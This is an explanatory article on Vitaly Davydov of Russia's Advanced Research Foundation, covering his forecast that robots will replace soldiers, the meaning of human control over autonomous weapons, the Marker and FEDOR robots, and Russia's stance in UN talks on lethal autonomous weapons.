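# Vitaly Davydov on Combat Robots and Military AI at Russia's Advanced Research Foundation

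## Davydov's office, the foundation's AI priorities and the comparison with DARPA

Vitaly Davydov is a Russian defence-research official who has spoken to the press as deputy director general of the Advanced Research Foundation, a state body that funds high-risk research with military uses. Journalists usually describe the foundation to foreign readers as Russia's DARPA, after the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Davydov drew attention abroad in April 2020, when he told the news agency RIA Novosti that robots would gradually replace living soldiers. *Robots Will Replace Soldiers In Combat, Says Russia* (Atherton, 2020) brought the remark to American readers. How seriously to take his forecast depends a good deal on the powers of his office.

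Davydov was already deputy director general in 2015. A TASS dispatch of 23 March, *No reduction in Advanced Research Foundation effectiveness expected despite funding cuts*, gives him that title and also identifies him as head of the foundation's Scientific and Technical Council. (The dispatch bears no year, but its budget figures fit 2015.) The second title suggests that he helped judge projects as well as present them to journalists. The news reports that quote him don't include his date of appointment, his education or his earlier career, or indicate whether he still has the job in 2026.

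In March 2015 the government expected to cut the foundation's budget for that year by about ten per cent, from a planned 4.5 billion roubles, which was a billion more than the year before. Davydov said that some current projects would run longer and some new ones would start later, but that the effectiveness of the research would not suffer much. An official defending a budget would be expected to say this, but it is still relevant to the completion dates he gives, because it shows that he was prepared to delay projects before compromising on other aspects of them.

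### What the foundation can decide

Vladimir Putin signed the law creating the foundation in October 2012. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Russia Building DARPA-like Agency*, about 100 staff were to oversee some 150 research efforts under the Defence Ministry. In January 2013 Putin named a 14-member board of trustees chaired by Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister in charge of the defence industry, who announced it on Facebook, according to TASS. The first director, the retired lieutenant general Andrei Grigoriev, was appointed within days. The Moscow Times' *Military Research Agency Chief Appointed* (2013) reported that Rogozin had been looking for "a fireball who has a sense for the newest". In *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, Anna Nadibaidze (2022) sorts the foundation's work into three themes, future soldiers, weapons and cyberweapons, and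 counts about 40 projects in 2020, run with laboratories and universities across the country.

Projects at the foundation end in a demonstrator, a working prototype that shows that a technology works. The foundation's own presentation, *О Фонде перспективных исследований*, places its technologies at levels 5 to 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. At those levels a model or prototype works in conditions that resemble real use, while at level 9 the finished system has proved itself in service. For defence and security projects, the foundation then gives the rights to the state free of charge. From 2013 to 2023 its work produced 878 "results of intellectual activity", a Russian legal term that includes patents, software and know-how. It transferred 253 of them to federal agencies and state corporations and licensed 514 to other organisations, but holding the rights to a component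 does not mean that a ministry has bought a weapon.

In the English version of the 2020 interview, dfnc.ru's *Combat Robot “Marker” to be Completed in 2021*, Davydov says that the foundation has no authority to put Marker, its experimental armed ground robot, into service. The foundation's job is to study advanced technologies and prove that they could lead to weapons and equipment. "Relevant governmental customers" then decide whether to order a particular machine. Davydov gave this as the reason for the foundation's close contact with its likely customers, which he said included the National Guard, the Federal Security Service and the ministries responsible for defence, industry and emergencies.

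Davydov's forecasts therefore deserve different weights. It is fair to hold him to a date for a demonstrator, because his own organisation pays for and supervises the work. His prediction that machines will take soldiers' places depends on what generals and procurement officials do with budgets he does not control. He may know their wishes well, since the foundation deals with them constantly, but he cannot commit them to anything.

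### From an artificial operator to other countries' chatbots

The foundation's AI priorities are institutional positions set out by other officials or the foundation itself, not statements by Davydov.

Sergei Garbuk, another deputy head, made the boldest of these statements in June 2015, when he told RIA Novosti that Russia would have its own robots with advanced artificial intelligence within seven to ten years. RUSSOFT's *Russia hopes to create robots with artificial intelligence within 7-to-10 years* (2015) gives an account in English. Garbuk admitted that Russia's existing robots had no AI yet, but said scientists were very close. He envisaged a "man-made operator" that could solve problems requiring intelligence and take over from the person who now solves them. It might control military machinery, pick out terrorists in a crowd or do the work of flight control staff at an airport. He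 expected an information system built on entirely new architectural principles. To find it, the foundation would hold an open-ended competition, setting tasks, defining levels of performance and paying the teams that reached them.

Three years later the plans had shrunk to something an engineer could schedule. In March 2018 the foundation announced that it had prepared proposals on AI standards for the Defence Ministry. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), from a US research organisation that does much of its work for the Navy, gives the four lines along which the foundation wanted AI development to run:

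- image recognition
- speech recognition
- control of autonomous systems
- support for weapons over their life cycle, meaning maintenance and logistics

An article from AFPC, the American Foreign Policy Council, has the same four and describes the purpose as standardising AI development for the ministry.

The list is more modest than the phrase "military AI" might suggest. Two of the items concern perception, and a third concerns equipment maintenance. Only the control of autonomous systems involves machines that act by themselves, and the summaries of the proposals contain nothing about who or what decides to fire. These were also only proposals, as the foundation can neither order robots into service nor set the army's technical standards.

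Some of the foundation's projects match the list fairly well. In 2019, as CNA notes, the foundation said that it would use AI to interpret images from space for security and defence. Marker and the underwater vehicle Vityaz fit the list's entry on control of autonomous systems. The foundation developed Vityaz with the Defence Ministry and the Rubin design bureau. On 8 May 2020 Vityaz reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench and navigated there on its own. This was a significant achievement in autonomy, although the sea floor is an easier setting than a battlefield, where a robot may have to recognise civilians and operate under fire.

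By 2025 the foundation had an AI centre, headed by Ruslan Bakeev. His slides, *Тренды в генеративном ИИ, вызовы и перспективы* (Бакеев, 2025), deal with generative AI, which produces text, images and video. Bakeev lists DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5 from China and GPT-4o, Sora and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the United States as the key releases of 2024, but no Russian models.

Much of the rest concerns the risks of depending on such systems. Bakeev sees the main danger in a machine's ability to win people's trust on its own, through sustained conversation and content tailored to their culture and language, and eventually to shape what whole groups of users read. He cites the DeepSeek chatbot, which he argues gives politically convenient answers that vary with the language of the conversation. He also cites two foreign generators, FLUX and Wan2.1, which could not depict a Soviet uniform or a St George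 ribbon, the orange-and-black Russian military symbol. His remedy was to collect suitable pictures and fine-tune FLUX on them, which still meant relying on a foreign model. He also recommends expert oversight, transparent algorithms and teaching people digital literacy. The slides do not mention weapons, but they were made for a public talk on generative AI, so this is weak evidence about the centre's other work.

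### The 2015 forecast after eleven years

Garbuk's forecast was for 2022 to 2025, a period that has now passed. As a forecast about the world, it holds up better than most forecasts of its time. Software that solves problems "requiring intelligence" arrived within ten years, and it was based on a new architecture. Bakeev's timeline dates the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, to 2017, two years after Garbuk spoke.

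Garbuk's forecast was less accurate for Russian robots, however, which were his subject. His example about faces in a crowd came closest to being realised, since CNA reported in July 2020 that facial recognition was spreading across Russia. But recognising a face already on a list is a much more limited task than identifying a terrorist. People still largely controlled military machinery. At the start of 2022 Nadibaidze judged that Russia was better at automated and remotely controlled weapons than at integrating machine learning. Most of its uncrewed vehicles were still in development, and operators remotely steered those in use.

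Far more machines have appeared in the war in Ukraine since then, but that picture has not changed much. In a May 2026 report, the Ukrainian organisation StateWatch (2026) describes serial production of several Russian ground robots, with between a few dozen and several hundred of a model delivered to the front. The robots are still remotely controlled, though some contain elements of AI, and the report gives their weak autonomy as the reason a full "war of robots" has not come about. As a Ukrainian group, StateWatch has a stake in how Russian weapons are portrayed, but its finding on autonomy agrees with Nadibaidze's from four years earlier, and an organisation trying to raise the alarm would have had more reason to exaggerate the robots' autonomy than to play it down.

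The state still describes home-grown AI as a work in progress. On 26 November 2026 Putin said Russia was betting on "sovereign" foundation models, large general-purpose models under national control, and would keep developing them, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия делает ставку на суверенные фундаментальные модели ИИ, заявил Путин* (2026). The draft federal budget for 2027 to 2029 sets aside more than 35 billion roubles for the national AI project, according to РИА Новости's *На проект "Искусственный интеллект" выделят более 35 миллиардов рублей* (2026). That is about 12 billion a year, separate from the foundation's own budget.

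### How far the comparison with DARPA goes

The foundation's resemblance to DARPA was deliberate. DARPA dates from 1958 and is part of the US Department of Defense. Its task, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), is "catalyzing the development of technologies" that keep the US military ahead. The Russian founders wanted the foundation to be as willing to take risks, and Rogozin called it a "scientific and technological predator". The foundation also borrowed DARPA's methods. In *The Russian Military Wants Students to Design Its New Underwater Drone*, Bendett (2018) likened one of the foundation's contests to DARPA's Grand Challenges, which were prize contests for driverless vehicles. DARPA also has the limit that Davydov described, since the armed services decide for themselves what they will buy.

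The comparison with DARPA is weaker on funding. The Moscow Times (2014) put the foundation's budget for that year at 3.3 billion roubles, then worth 100 million dollars, and DARPA's at close to 3 billion dollars, about thirty times as much. For 2021 Nadibaidze gives an estimate of 63 million dollars, only about a fiftieth of even DARPA's 2014 budget. The foundation's budget had not really shrunk in roubles. At the average exchange rate of 2021, 63 million dollars was roughly 4.6 billion roubles, almost exactly what the government had planned for 2015 before the cuts. But between 2014 and 2021 the rouble had lost more than half its dollar value, and prices in Russia had risen. Russian engineers cost less than American ones, so the dollar figures overstate the gap in work done, though not by a factor of thirty.

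The number of projects also stayed well below the 150 research efforts originally planned in 2012. RUSSOFT reported 49 approved projects in 2015, 26 of them under way, and the count for 2020 was about 40. A "project" and a "research effort" may not mean the same thing, so the shortfall could be smaller than it looks.

Igor Korotchenko, editor of the magazine *National Defense*, thought money was the lesser problem. He told The Moscow Times that Russia "lacks the specialists to identify the promising areas" for breakthroughs. In April 2018, the business daily RBC published an article by the journalist Ivan Cheberko on why Russia would not have its own DARPA. Nadibaidze cites the article for the criticism that the foundation starts no projects and only supports ideas that others have developed.

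Garbuk's remarks of 2015 partly support the critics. He said the foundation never launched a project without clear interest from an end customer, and that with AI it wanted to fund the best of the work that had "been under way for a long time" and bring it into a system. This rule protects a small budget from waste, but it also screens out ideas that no ministry has thought to request, which an agency on the American model exists to find. On the other hand, DARPA itself runs no laboratories and pays outsiders for nearly everything. It initiates research by having its programme managers choose the problems, and Garbuk's competition, with tasks and thresholds set by the foundation, would have worked in much the same way. The state newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* treated the foundation as a rival to DARPA in a February 2021 article headlined "The Advanced Research Foundation Challenges the American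 DARPA".

In the war years, the criticism that the foundation is a supporter has been more accurate than the boast. According to StateWatch, two pro-government volunteer organisations, the Kulibin Club and the People's Front, play a considerable part in developing many of Russia's ground robots, and the foundation helps fund this work. The robots are simple machines that soldiers need now. Funding them may be a sensible use of a small budget in wartime, but it is very different from the high-risk research that the 2012 law was meant to support.

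## Robots in place of soldiers, with people in control

RIA Novosti published its interview with Davydov on 21 April 2020, under a headline about "terminators" replacing living soldiers. Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues (2021) translate more of the main passage than the press reports of the time did in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, a CNA survey for the Pentagon. In their version, Davydov says that no country, Russia included, will give up combat robots "if we do not want people to continue to die" in battle. He calls the robots the soldiers' "brethren" and expects them gradually to replace living fighters because they can act faster, more accurately and more selectively. But he says a person "will set the task and [retain] control of the actions of robots" (the translators supplied the bracketed verb).

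That last sentence matters because "combat robot" (*boevoy robot*) is the usual Russian term for any armed uncrewed machine, whether a soldier steers it by radio or it works partly by itself. The forecast alone could describe an army of remote-controlled vehicles or one of machines that choose their own targets.

### What it means to control a robot

Human control of a weapon can be more or less strict. Under the strictest arrangement, an operator approves each shot. Under supervision, the robot may fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under task-setting, a commander chooses the robot's task and sends it off to do it.

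Davydov explicitly mentions task-setting, but it is less clear what "control" adds, because the English word can translate two Russian ones. *Upravlenie* means steering or commanding a machine, while *kontrol* usually means checking on it or supervising it. The English translation doesn't show which word Davydov used. If it was *kontrol* or its verb, he was promising human supervision, perhaps of a fairly distant kind. Neither word necessarily means that a person approves every shot.

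A weapon can have a supervisor and still count as autonomous. Edmonds and colleagues quote the US Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets that an operator has selected. So of the three kinds of control, only approval clearly rules out an autonomous weapon, and Davydov did not promise approval.

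Edmonds and colleagues found that the Russian military lacked a clear set of official definitions for autonomy. The Defence Ministry's encyclopaedia describes a robotic system as one that acts "both autonomously and with an operator in the control loop", and the entry covers mine-clearing machines as well as tank destroyers. Davydov's vagueness may therefore be ordinary for the field.

### Saving soldiers

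Davydov first argues that robots can save lives by taking soldiers' places in battle, so no country that cares about its soldiers will give robots up. As an argument for keeping people out of the line of fire, this is hard to fault. Viktor Bondarev, a former head of Russia's Aerospace Forces, made the same case in 2021, saying the army can send robots where an enemy might ambush a human unit, because no one dies when a robot is lost.

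Robots protect soldiers by keeping them at a distance, and a remote-controlled robot does this as well as an autonomous one. An operator who sits two kilometres behind the front and approves every shot is as safe as if the robot had chosen the target itself. Protecting soldiers therefore justifies autonomy only if there is a further reason. One possible reason is that radio links can fail or be jammed, and if a robot stops when it loses its link, soldiers have to finish the job. Another is Russia's serious demographic problems, which Bondarev also mentioned. A remote-controlled robot keeps one soldier out of danger but still occupies that soldier full time. An army short of people would want each operator to run several machines, which would then have to do more by themselves. Davydov gave neither reason in the quoted passage.

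His argument also concerns mainly the lives of one side. The "people" a Russian robot saves are the Russian soldiers it replaces. Enemy soldiers face the same danger as before, or more if the robot shoots better than a soldier. Whether civilians are safer depends on how well the robot can tell them from combatants, not on how far soldiers are from the fighting. A government that expects few casualties of its own may also be more willing to start or prolong a fight.

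Davydov's claim that no country will abstain is also too strong. Most states gave up anti-personnel mines under the 1997 Ottawa treaty, even though mines protect the troops who lay them. But Russia and the United States never joined, and several of Russia's neighbours have left the treaty since the invasion of Ukraine. Davydov's claim looks sound as a prediction about large military powers or countries that feel threatened.

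### Speed against approval

The other argument for using robots in place of soldiers is that they act faster, more accurately and more selectively than people. The claim about speed is the easiest to accept, but speed is also the hardest of the three to reconcile with the promise to keep people in control.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a robot detects a target that will be visible for three seconds, and its operator needs eight seconds to look at the picture, judge it and approve a shot. The approval comes five seconds after the target has gone. Now suppose the robot may fire by itself after one second, while the operator watches with a stop button. The operator still needs eight seconds to judge the target, so an order to stop would come seven seconds after the shot. That is too late to prevent a mistaken shot, though the order could keep the robot from making another.

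The same operator would not have enough time to control five robots, even if targets stayed in view long enough to be approved. If each robot found a possible target every thirty seconds, one robot would require two decisions a minute, or sixteen seconds of the operator's time. Five robots would require ten decisions a minute, or eighty seconds. The operator would fall further behind every minute or start approving targets without really looking. Supervision would also suffer, because an operator who checked the five robots in turn, for eight seconds each, would leave each one unwatched for 32 seconds out of every 40.

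Setting the task is the only kind of control that is unaffected in both cases, because the commander finished it before the first target appeared. Supervision is weakened, but people can still use it to stop an attack that has begun to go wrong.

How much the wait for human approval matters depends on how long the target stays in view. A parked lorry or a gun position may stay in view for ten minutes, so an eight-second wait makes almost no difference, but the robot's speed is also of almost no benefit. An army benefits from machine speed mostly when there is no time to ask a person. Air defence is the familiar example, and Edmonds and colleagues cite a July 2020 report in *Izvestia* that Russia's Pantsir system would be able to repel attacks without an operator. They also record a claim by the state defence conglomerate Rostec that its control system for groups of robots made combat systems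 three times as effective by minimising human participation in command. That figure comes from the manufacturer and deserves little trust, but it does show that Rostec was using reduced human control as a selling point in the same period in which Davydov was promising to keep people in control.

An essay from the Hoover Institution openly accepts that people will have less direct control as robots outpace them. The human moves from being "in the loop", working the weapon, to being "on the loop", writing the algorithms by which it operates. The human makes no operational decisions during the fighting but supposedly remains in "ultimate control". "Control" in this sense means much less than a listener would take from Davydov's sentence.

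Davydov could reasonably reply that a commander controls a weapon by choosing where, when and against what to use it, and does not need to be present at each shot. Suppose the commander sends the five robots for half an hour to a strip of ground that civilians have left, and allows them to attack only tanks. The commander then makes the important judgement beforehand, with maps and reconnaissance and no eight-second deadline. Such a commander may well have more real control than a tired operator pressing "approve" ten times a minute.

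How well such limits work depends on the machine. iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on the regulation of autonomous weapons, argued in 2019 that they may help a commander mitigate the bad effects of autonomy but do not make the system more predictable. A robot that mistakes tractors for tanks will still do so inside the permitted strip, and the limits only reduce the number of tractors it is likely to encounter. They help least on long missions and in places where civilians come and go.

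So the reply depends on Davydov's claim that robots can act "selectively". If they distinguish targets better than soldiers do, setting the task carefully might give people enough control. He offered no evidence for this in the passage, and little was available. A year later, Edmonds and colleagues judged that Russia did not yet appear able to produce the fully autonomous vehicles the foundation had in mind.

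### The director, the general and the ministry

Edmonds and colleagues present Davydov as echoing his superior, Andrei Grigoriev, who told RIA Novosti in July 2016 that there would be "a war of operators and machines". Soldiers would no longer shoot at each other on the battlefield, and the soldier would "gradually turn into an operator" and move away from the fighting. Both men are concerned about casualties and use the word "gradually", but Grigoriev's forecast is more cautious because every robot in it could be remote-controlled. Davydov expects soldiers to be replaced by something faster and more discriminating, which suggests that the machine would make some of the judgments.

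General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, head of the General Staff's Military Academy, went further in 2021. In an article on trends in military technology in the journal *Voennaya Mysl*, he described robots gaining the ability to act autonomously, with a transition from "robot control" to "setting tasks for the robot". Davydov had said that people would both set the task and control the robot, whereas Zarudnitsky described the first replacing the second. Zarudnitsky probably meant control in the narrow sense of steering, in which case the two statements are compatible, because people could stop steering the robot and still supervise it. However, he does not mention supervision in the passage that Edmonds and colleagues translate.

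Neither statement is a policy, but a general who trains senior officers is closer than Davydov to the people who will decide what the army buys. The foundation cannot make that decision. Others on the military side had already asked for more independent robots. According to The Moscow Times' *Russian Army to Introduce New 'Robot Warriors'* (2016), Pavel Popov of the Defence Ministry's leadership spoke of combat robots "able to act independently on the battlefield", in special units under a single control system. Researchers at the ministry's 3rd Central Scientific Research Institute went further. Interfax's *Russian combat robots may be allowed to use weapons independently* reports that they proposed, in a 2018 collection of articles, giving robots systems that would let them use their weapons independently, because they would have to cope with uncertain situations. That would leave no room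 for a person to approve each shot.

Edmonds and colleagues found a prevalent view among Russian military thinkers that an operator must stay in the decision cycle, for ethical reasons and to avoid unintended military consequences. They also found predictions that total autonomy was inevitable, which they attributed partly to Russian interpretations of American intentions. Davydov's statement has elements of both, since it opens with inevitability and closes with the operator.

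### How others read him

Most English-speaking readers saw the statement without its ending. Kelsey Atherton's article in *Forbes* on 30 April 2020 opened by saying that for Russia, replacing soldiers with robots was "a matter of when, not if". The opening, which the think tank CNAS also posted on its website, includes the sentence about robotic "brothers" but omits the one about the person who sets the task. Atherton connected the remark to a broader Russian effort to add autonomous capabilities to the existing military.

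Three days later, Al Bawaba's *Will Russia Replace Human Soldiers With Robots?* (2020), a summary of the *Forbes* article, changed the remark again, turning Davydov's forecast into something Russia was "reportedly aiming" to do. It left out the sentence on human control but repeated *Forbes*'s concern about the ethics of letting an autonomous machine decide to kill, so readers saw the concern without learning that Davydov had said anything about it. The Lifeboat Foundation's website reposted part of Atherton's text under the comment "Ban Killer Robots!" and a warning that civilian deaths from robots' mistakes were imminent. One repost is poor evidence of public opinion, but it illustrates how readers could take the shortened version.

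In comments that Al Bawaba took from *Forbes*, Samuel Bendett focused more on Russia's plans than on the forecast. He thought experience in Syria had undoubtedly influenced Russia's classified roadmap for military robotics, and said the Defence Ministry was discussing the eventual use of robot swarms. Approving each shot is least practical with swarms, for the reason illustrated by the operator with five robots. The following year, a CNA survey that Bendett co-wrote printed Davydov's statement with its ending included.

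The omission made Davydov sound more reckless than he was. Restoring the sentence corrects that, but he did not promise in it that a human would decide each time whether to kill.

According to RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, published in March 2023, the Russian military wants uncrewed systems to replace soldiers and not merely support them, which agrees with Davydov's "supplant". Its leaders "might endorse" fully autonomous systems if these become technologically feasible, which was still some way off in the early 2020s. RAND placed Russia behind the United States, Israel and China, and noted that the first Russian armed drone entered service only in late 2020, after Davydov's interview. Nadibaidze likewise considered machine learning the weaker side of Russia's weapons. Continued human control in those years is therefore weak evidence of restraint,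 because Russia had little opportunity to do without it.

### Russia's position in the UN talks

Davydov spoke to a news agency as a research official and did not represent Russia in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Russia's diplomats have had to explain at greater length what they mean by human control, but their formula leaves open much the same questions as his. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

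In 2021 Russia told the convention's expert group that it was committed to maintaining human control over lethal autonomous weapons, however "advanced" they might be. In its 2024 submission to the UN, it called human control an important constraint and said that a weapon's control system should allow "a human operator or the upper-level control system" to intervene and change how the weapon operates or switch it off. It also said that states should choose their own forms of control, which could include "means other than direct control", and listed greater reliability and fault tolerance first among these means. A year later Russia applied nearly the same wording to all weapons with AI technologies and added that a human being is always responsible for decisions to use force.

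Two parts of this go beyond anything Davydov said. The first is the "or" in the clause on intervention, which appears to allow the upper-level control system, which might itself be largely automatic, to intervene. The second is reliability, a property of the machine that may make human control less necessary but does not mean that a person controls the weapon.

*No New Rules Needed*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point, describes the Russian view as placing legal accountability on the person who sets the task, meaning the commander or official who assigns a mission and orders its execution. Russia has repeatedly rejected "meaningful human control" as an international standard, calling it inappropriate and unrelated to existing law. The Russian Federation (2024) also maintained that existing international law applies fully to these weapons and does not need to be adapted.

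Russia has defended Geneva as the forum for talks as firmly as it has defended its position on the substance. In November 2024 its Foreign Ministry objected to a General Assembly resolution, saying that the sponsors really wanted parallel talks in New York and that Geneva was the only suitable place. Russia has a veto in the Geneva talks but not in the General Assembly.

By 2026 the expert group's task was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations' *Provisional agenda*. The draft under discussion in March called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Russia and the United States still opposed any new binding instrument. Shortly before the convention's members met in November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on rules to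 prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability.

On 21 November 2026, after a week of UN talks and a last session that ran past four in the morning, the member states agreed to work out new rules within two years but left open whether these would be legally binding. According to a Reuters report, The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Russian objections over procedure had forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. In the Associated Press account, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction. These groups were campaigning for a treaty and had reason to blame someone, but Reuters and the Associated Press agree that Russia did much to weaken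 the result.

The robot in the earlier illustration, which fires after one second and has a stop button, would probably satisfy the Russian formula because an operator can switch it off and a commander is responsible for sending it. Whether it would also satisfy the draft's "context appropriate human judgment and control" depends on how the negotiators interpret that phrase, which they have until 2028 to decide.

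## Marker and FEDOR: what was promised and what followed

In the interview in which he forecast that robots would replace soldiers, Davydov also made promises about Marker that are easier to check. "The project should be finalised in 2021," he said in dfnc.ru's English version. By then the foundation and its partner, the company Android Technology, would have a demonstrator made up of five robotic platforms. These would carry small arms, a machine gun, grenade launchers, drones and cartridges for launching loitering munitions, which are drones that wait over an area and destroy a target by crashing into it. Global Times' *Russian Military Robot to Be Armed With Kamikaze Drones* (2020), a reprint from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that the Defence Ministry was closely monitoring the project. Davydov did not say that the army would buy Marker or use it in combat.

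Marker weighs three tonnes and looks like a small tank, on tracks or wheels. Work began in March 2018. Army Technology, a trade website, says its purpose is to test machine vision, communication, navigation, autonomous movement and group control. According to Popular Science's *Russia's Marker robot is a testbed for its next-gen military tech*, it was a testbed from the start and "never designed for combat", though later machines based on it would be. Sources disagree about whose idea it was. Army Technology says the foundation commissioned the robot, while Android Technics' own page, *Marker*, calls it an "initiative development" of the firm. The company's version would support the critics who say that the foundation only backs other people's ideas.

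### Driving itself and choosing targets itself

Reports on Marker use "autonomous" for two very different abilities. To drive itself, the robot takes a destination from an operator and finds its own route. It has to work out where it is, map the ground with its cameras and other sensors, and steer around obstacles. In group control, several vehicles do this together without getting in each other's way.

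To choose a target, the robot has to detect an object, identify it and decide whether to fire. Marker's combat version compares its sensor data with an electronic catalogue of target images in visible light and infrared. A match only identifies the object. An operator can still make the decision to shoot, and a robot that drives itself may play no part in that decision.

Success at driving is therefore poor evidence that a robot can target well. Enemy crews move their tanks, camouflage them and put out decoys, while obstacles like ditches stay where they are. Mistakes are also more serious in targeting, where misjudging a person may kill a civilian and not just leave the robot stuck on a slope.

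The boldest claims about targeting came from Oleg Martyanov, who ran the foundation's robotics centre, two months after Davydov's interview. In TASS's *Russia to conduct final tests on Marker combat robot in 2021*, he said that Marker had competed against professional trap shooters and hit flying discs many times faster than they did. That is plausible, since the gun mount turns several hundred degrees a second and a disc is easy to see against the sky. Martyanov also described a test of selective fire, in which the robot faced groups of 15 to 20 targets with signs showing an armed or an unarmed man, a serviceman or a civilian, and was to hit only those that posed a direct threat.

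TASS reported this as something Marker could already do, but Martyanov said, "We are teaching the Marker to determine the difference". He gave no error rate. This is the closest the foundation came to supporting Davydov's claim that robots act "more selectively" than people, but it doesn't show that Marker could recognize a frightened man running through a village with a spade as a civilian. In August 2023 the Russian magazine *Profile* again reported tests in which Marker shot faster and more accurately than a human, this time with a module combining a gun and a grenade launcher, but its speed and accuracy at the range had not been in doubt.

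### The tests of 2019 to 2021

Nearly all the information about the tests comes from the foundation or from Android Technology, and Army Technology's chronology, the fullest in English, names no sources. According to that chronology, Marker tracked and hit targets by itself at a military training ground in the Chelyabinsk region in August 2019. That October, the developers showed the results of the project's first stage at a robotics test site in Magnitogorsk. Rovery (2019), writing for the defence publisher Janes, reports that a module for launching a group of small reconnaissance drones was tested on 17 October.

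Popular Science reported that, in a demonstration that year, Marker moved in formation with 15 quadcopters and its turret followed the rifle scope of an infantry spotter. This wasn't autonomous targeting, because the spotter chose the target, but it was useful to demonstrate because it keeps a soldier behind cover while the robot draws the return fire.

The later tests were mostly about driving. The foundation reported fully autonomous navigation in winter conditions in December 2020. Shephard Media's *Russian UGVs make headway of sorts* cites the foundation's statement that Marker drove 100 kilometres fully autonomously in the summer of 2021. The claim rests on the foundation's word. If it is accurate, the result was respectable, though 100 kilometres of forest road would be much easier than the same distance across country.

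In October 2021 a wheeled Marker went to the space agency Roscosmos for trials at the Vostochny cosmodrome in Russia's Far East. Roscosmos was then headed by Dmitry Rogozin, the former chairman of the foundation's board. The robot's job was to patrol set routes and to recognise and intercept intruders. The National Interest's *Russia Looks to Combat Drones with Marker Robots* (2021) connected the trials with defence against drones. Guarding a spaceport suits such a robot better than war does, because the ground is known in advance and anyone who crosses the fence can reasonably be suspected.

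That December, as part of the acceptance tests, a group of four Markers followed a designated route to a destination in the Chelyabinsk region. In January 2022 Yevgeny Dudorov, the head of Android Technology, said, "We have completed the work on the Marker." He said the most important result was autonomous interaction within a group of ground robots.

Judging by this record, Davydov's predictions were fairly accurate. The project finished within weeks of his deadline, which is punctual for a defence project. Army Technology reports five platforms, two tracked and three wheeled, as he had said, although only four took part in the group test. The gun and the launcher for reconnaissance drones also existed.

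It is less clear whether Davydov's promise of modules that could carry loitering munitions was met. In EurAsian Times' *Russia’s ‘Tank Hunter’ Marker Robots Receive More Firepower*, Dudorov said that the company had developed a kamikaze drone for Marker, the BAS-80, and had tested it on the platform, but without explosive. A generous reader would count this as meeting the promise, but tests without explosive fall short of the "destruction of enemy targets" that Davydov described.

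The Defence Ministry's close interest is the hardest item to judge, because a ministry can watch a project without committing to it. Martyanov went further than Davydov and said the foundation would be ready to hand over "the results of our work" in 2021, which TASS reported as a handover of the robot itself. By February 2021 the foundation's director, Andrei Grigoriev, was more careful. According to TASS's *Marker robotic platform to be updated for testing*, he called Marker a concept for trying out the technologies of later generations of robots and said the ministry would develop the specific machines.

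### Marker goes to Donbas

In January 2022, as Russian forces massed, Popular Science predicted that Marker would not be used in any larger war with Ukraine. A year later, Rogozin took it to Ukraine. He had lost his job at Roscosmos in July 2022 and now led the "Tsar's Wolves", a volunteer group that aimed to improve Russian forces' technology. In January 2023, as Western countries prepared to send tanks to Ukraine, he began presenting Marker as an answer to the American Abrams and the German Leopard.

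On 2 February he announced that the first four Markers had arrived in Donbas. If only five existed, that was most of the fleet. Ukrainska Pravda's *Former head of Russian Space Corporation sends Russian combat "robots" to Donbas* (2023) quotes him, in translation, as saying that his team was "starting to download target images", working out combat algorithms and installing anti-tank weapons. So the talk of beating Abrams tanks came before the robot had the weapons or software to do it.

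Bendett was sceptical at the time. In Popular Science's *Russia’s robot tanklet is being pitched as an anti-armor tool*, he said that Marker had never had a real combat stress test, as far as public information went, and that its operators would probably steer it remotely to avoid losing it. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he noted that outsiders did not know whether Rogozin meant full remote control, a robot that drives itself while the operator picks the target, or a robot that picks targets and leaves the final decision to the operator. He thought using Marker for scouting made more sense than using it to fight tanks. The reconnaissance version can sit behind a wall and send up a drone on a power cable. Rogozin said the drone would see 15 to 20 kilometres from a height of 150 metres. Bendett also warned that soldiers might have to go out and retrieve a Marker that broke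 down under fire, which would defeat the purpose of sending a robot.

Little seems to have come of the deployment. StateWatch reports that in December 2024 Rogozin said the military customer had lost interest at the demonstration stage. This is second-hand, and Rogozin, who had promoted the robot, had reason to blame the customer. But his account fits what else is known. In April 2026 StateWatch still classed Marker as experimental, with serial production planned for a version carrying Kornet anti-tank missiles. StateWatch lists no combat use for Marker, though it does for many of the cheaper robots it covers.

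### FEDOR

FEDOR, the foundation's human-shaped robot, came from the same company and was meant mainly for rescue and other dangerous work. It can copy the movements of an operator in a special suit, so the operator can do skilled work in a dangerous place without being there. In 2017 Rogozin published footage of it firing pistols and denied that Russia was building a Terminator. In August 2019 Roscosmos sent it, under the name Skybot F-850, to the International Space Station, where it spent about ten days. Its developer later conceded that the design did not suit spacewalks and that FEDOR would not fly again. The English reports of Davydov's interview don't mention FEDOR, and we can learn little about infantry from how it was used.

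### Ground robots in the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a much harder test of Davydov's wider forecast than anything at Magnitogorsk. The war began badly for Russian combat robots. The best-known, the Uran-9, had lost contact with its operator 19 times during trials in Syria, and its gun fired late and could not fire on the move. StateWatch finds no sign of it at the front in Ukraine. Both armies came to need ground robots urgently only from 2023, as drones began to watch and strike almost everything within 10 to 15 kilometres of the front line, and they needed the robots mostly for transport.

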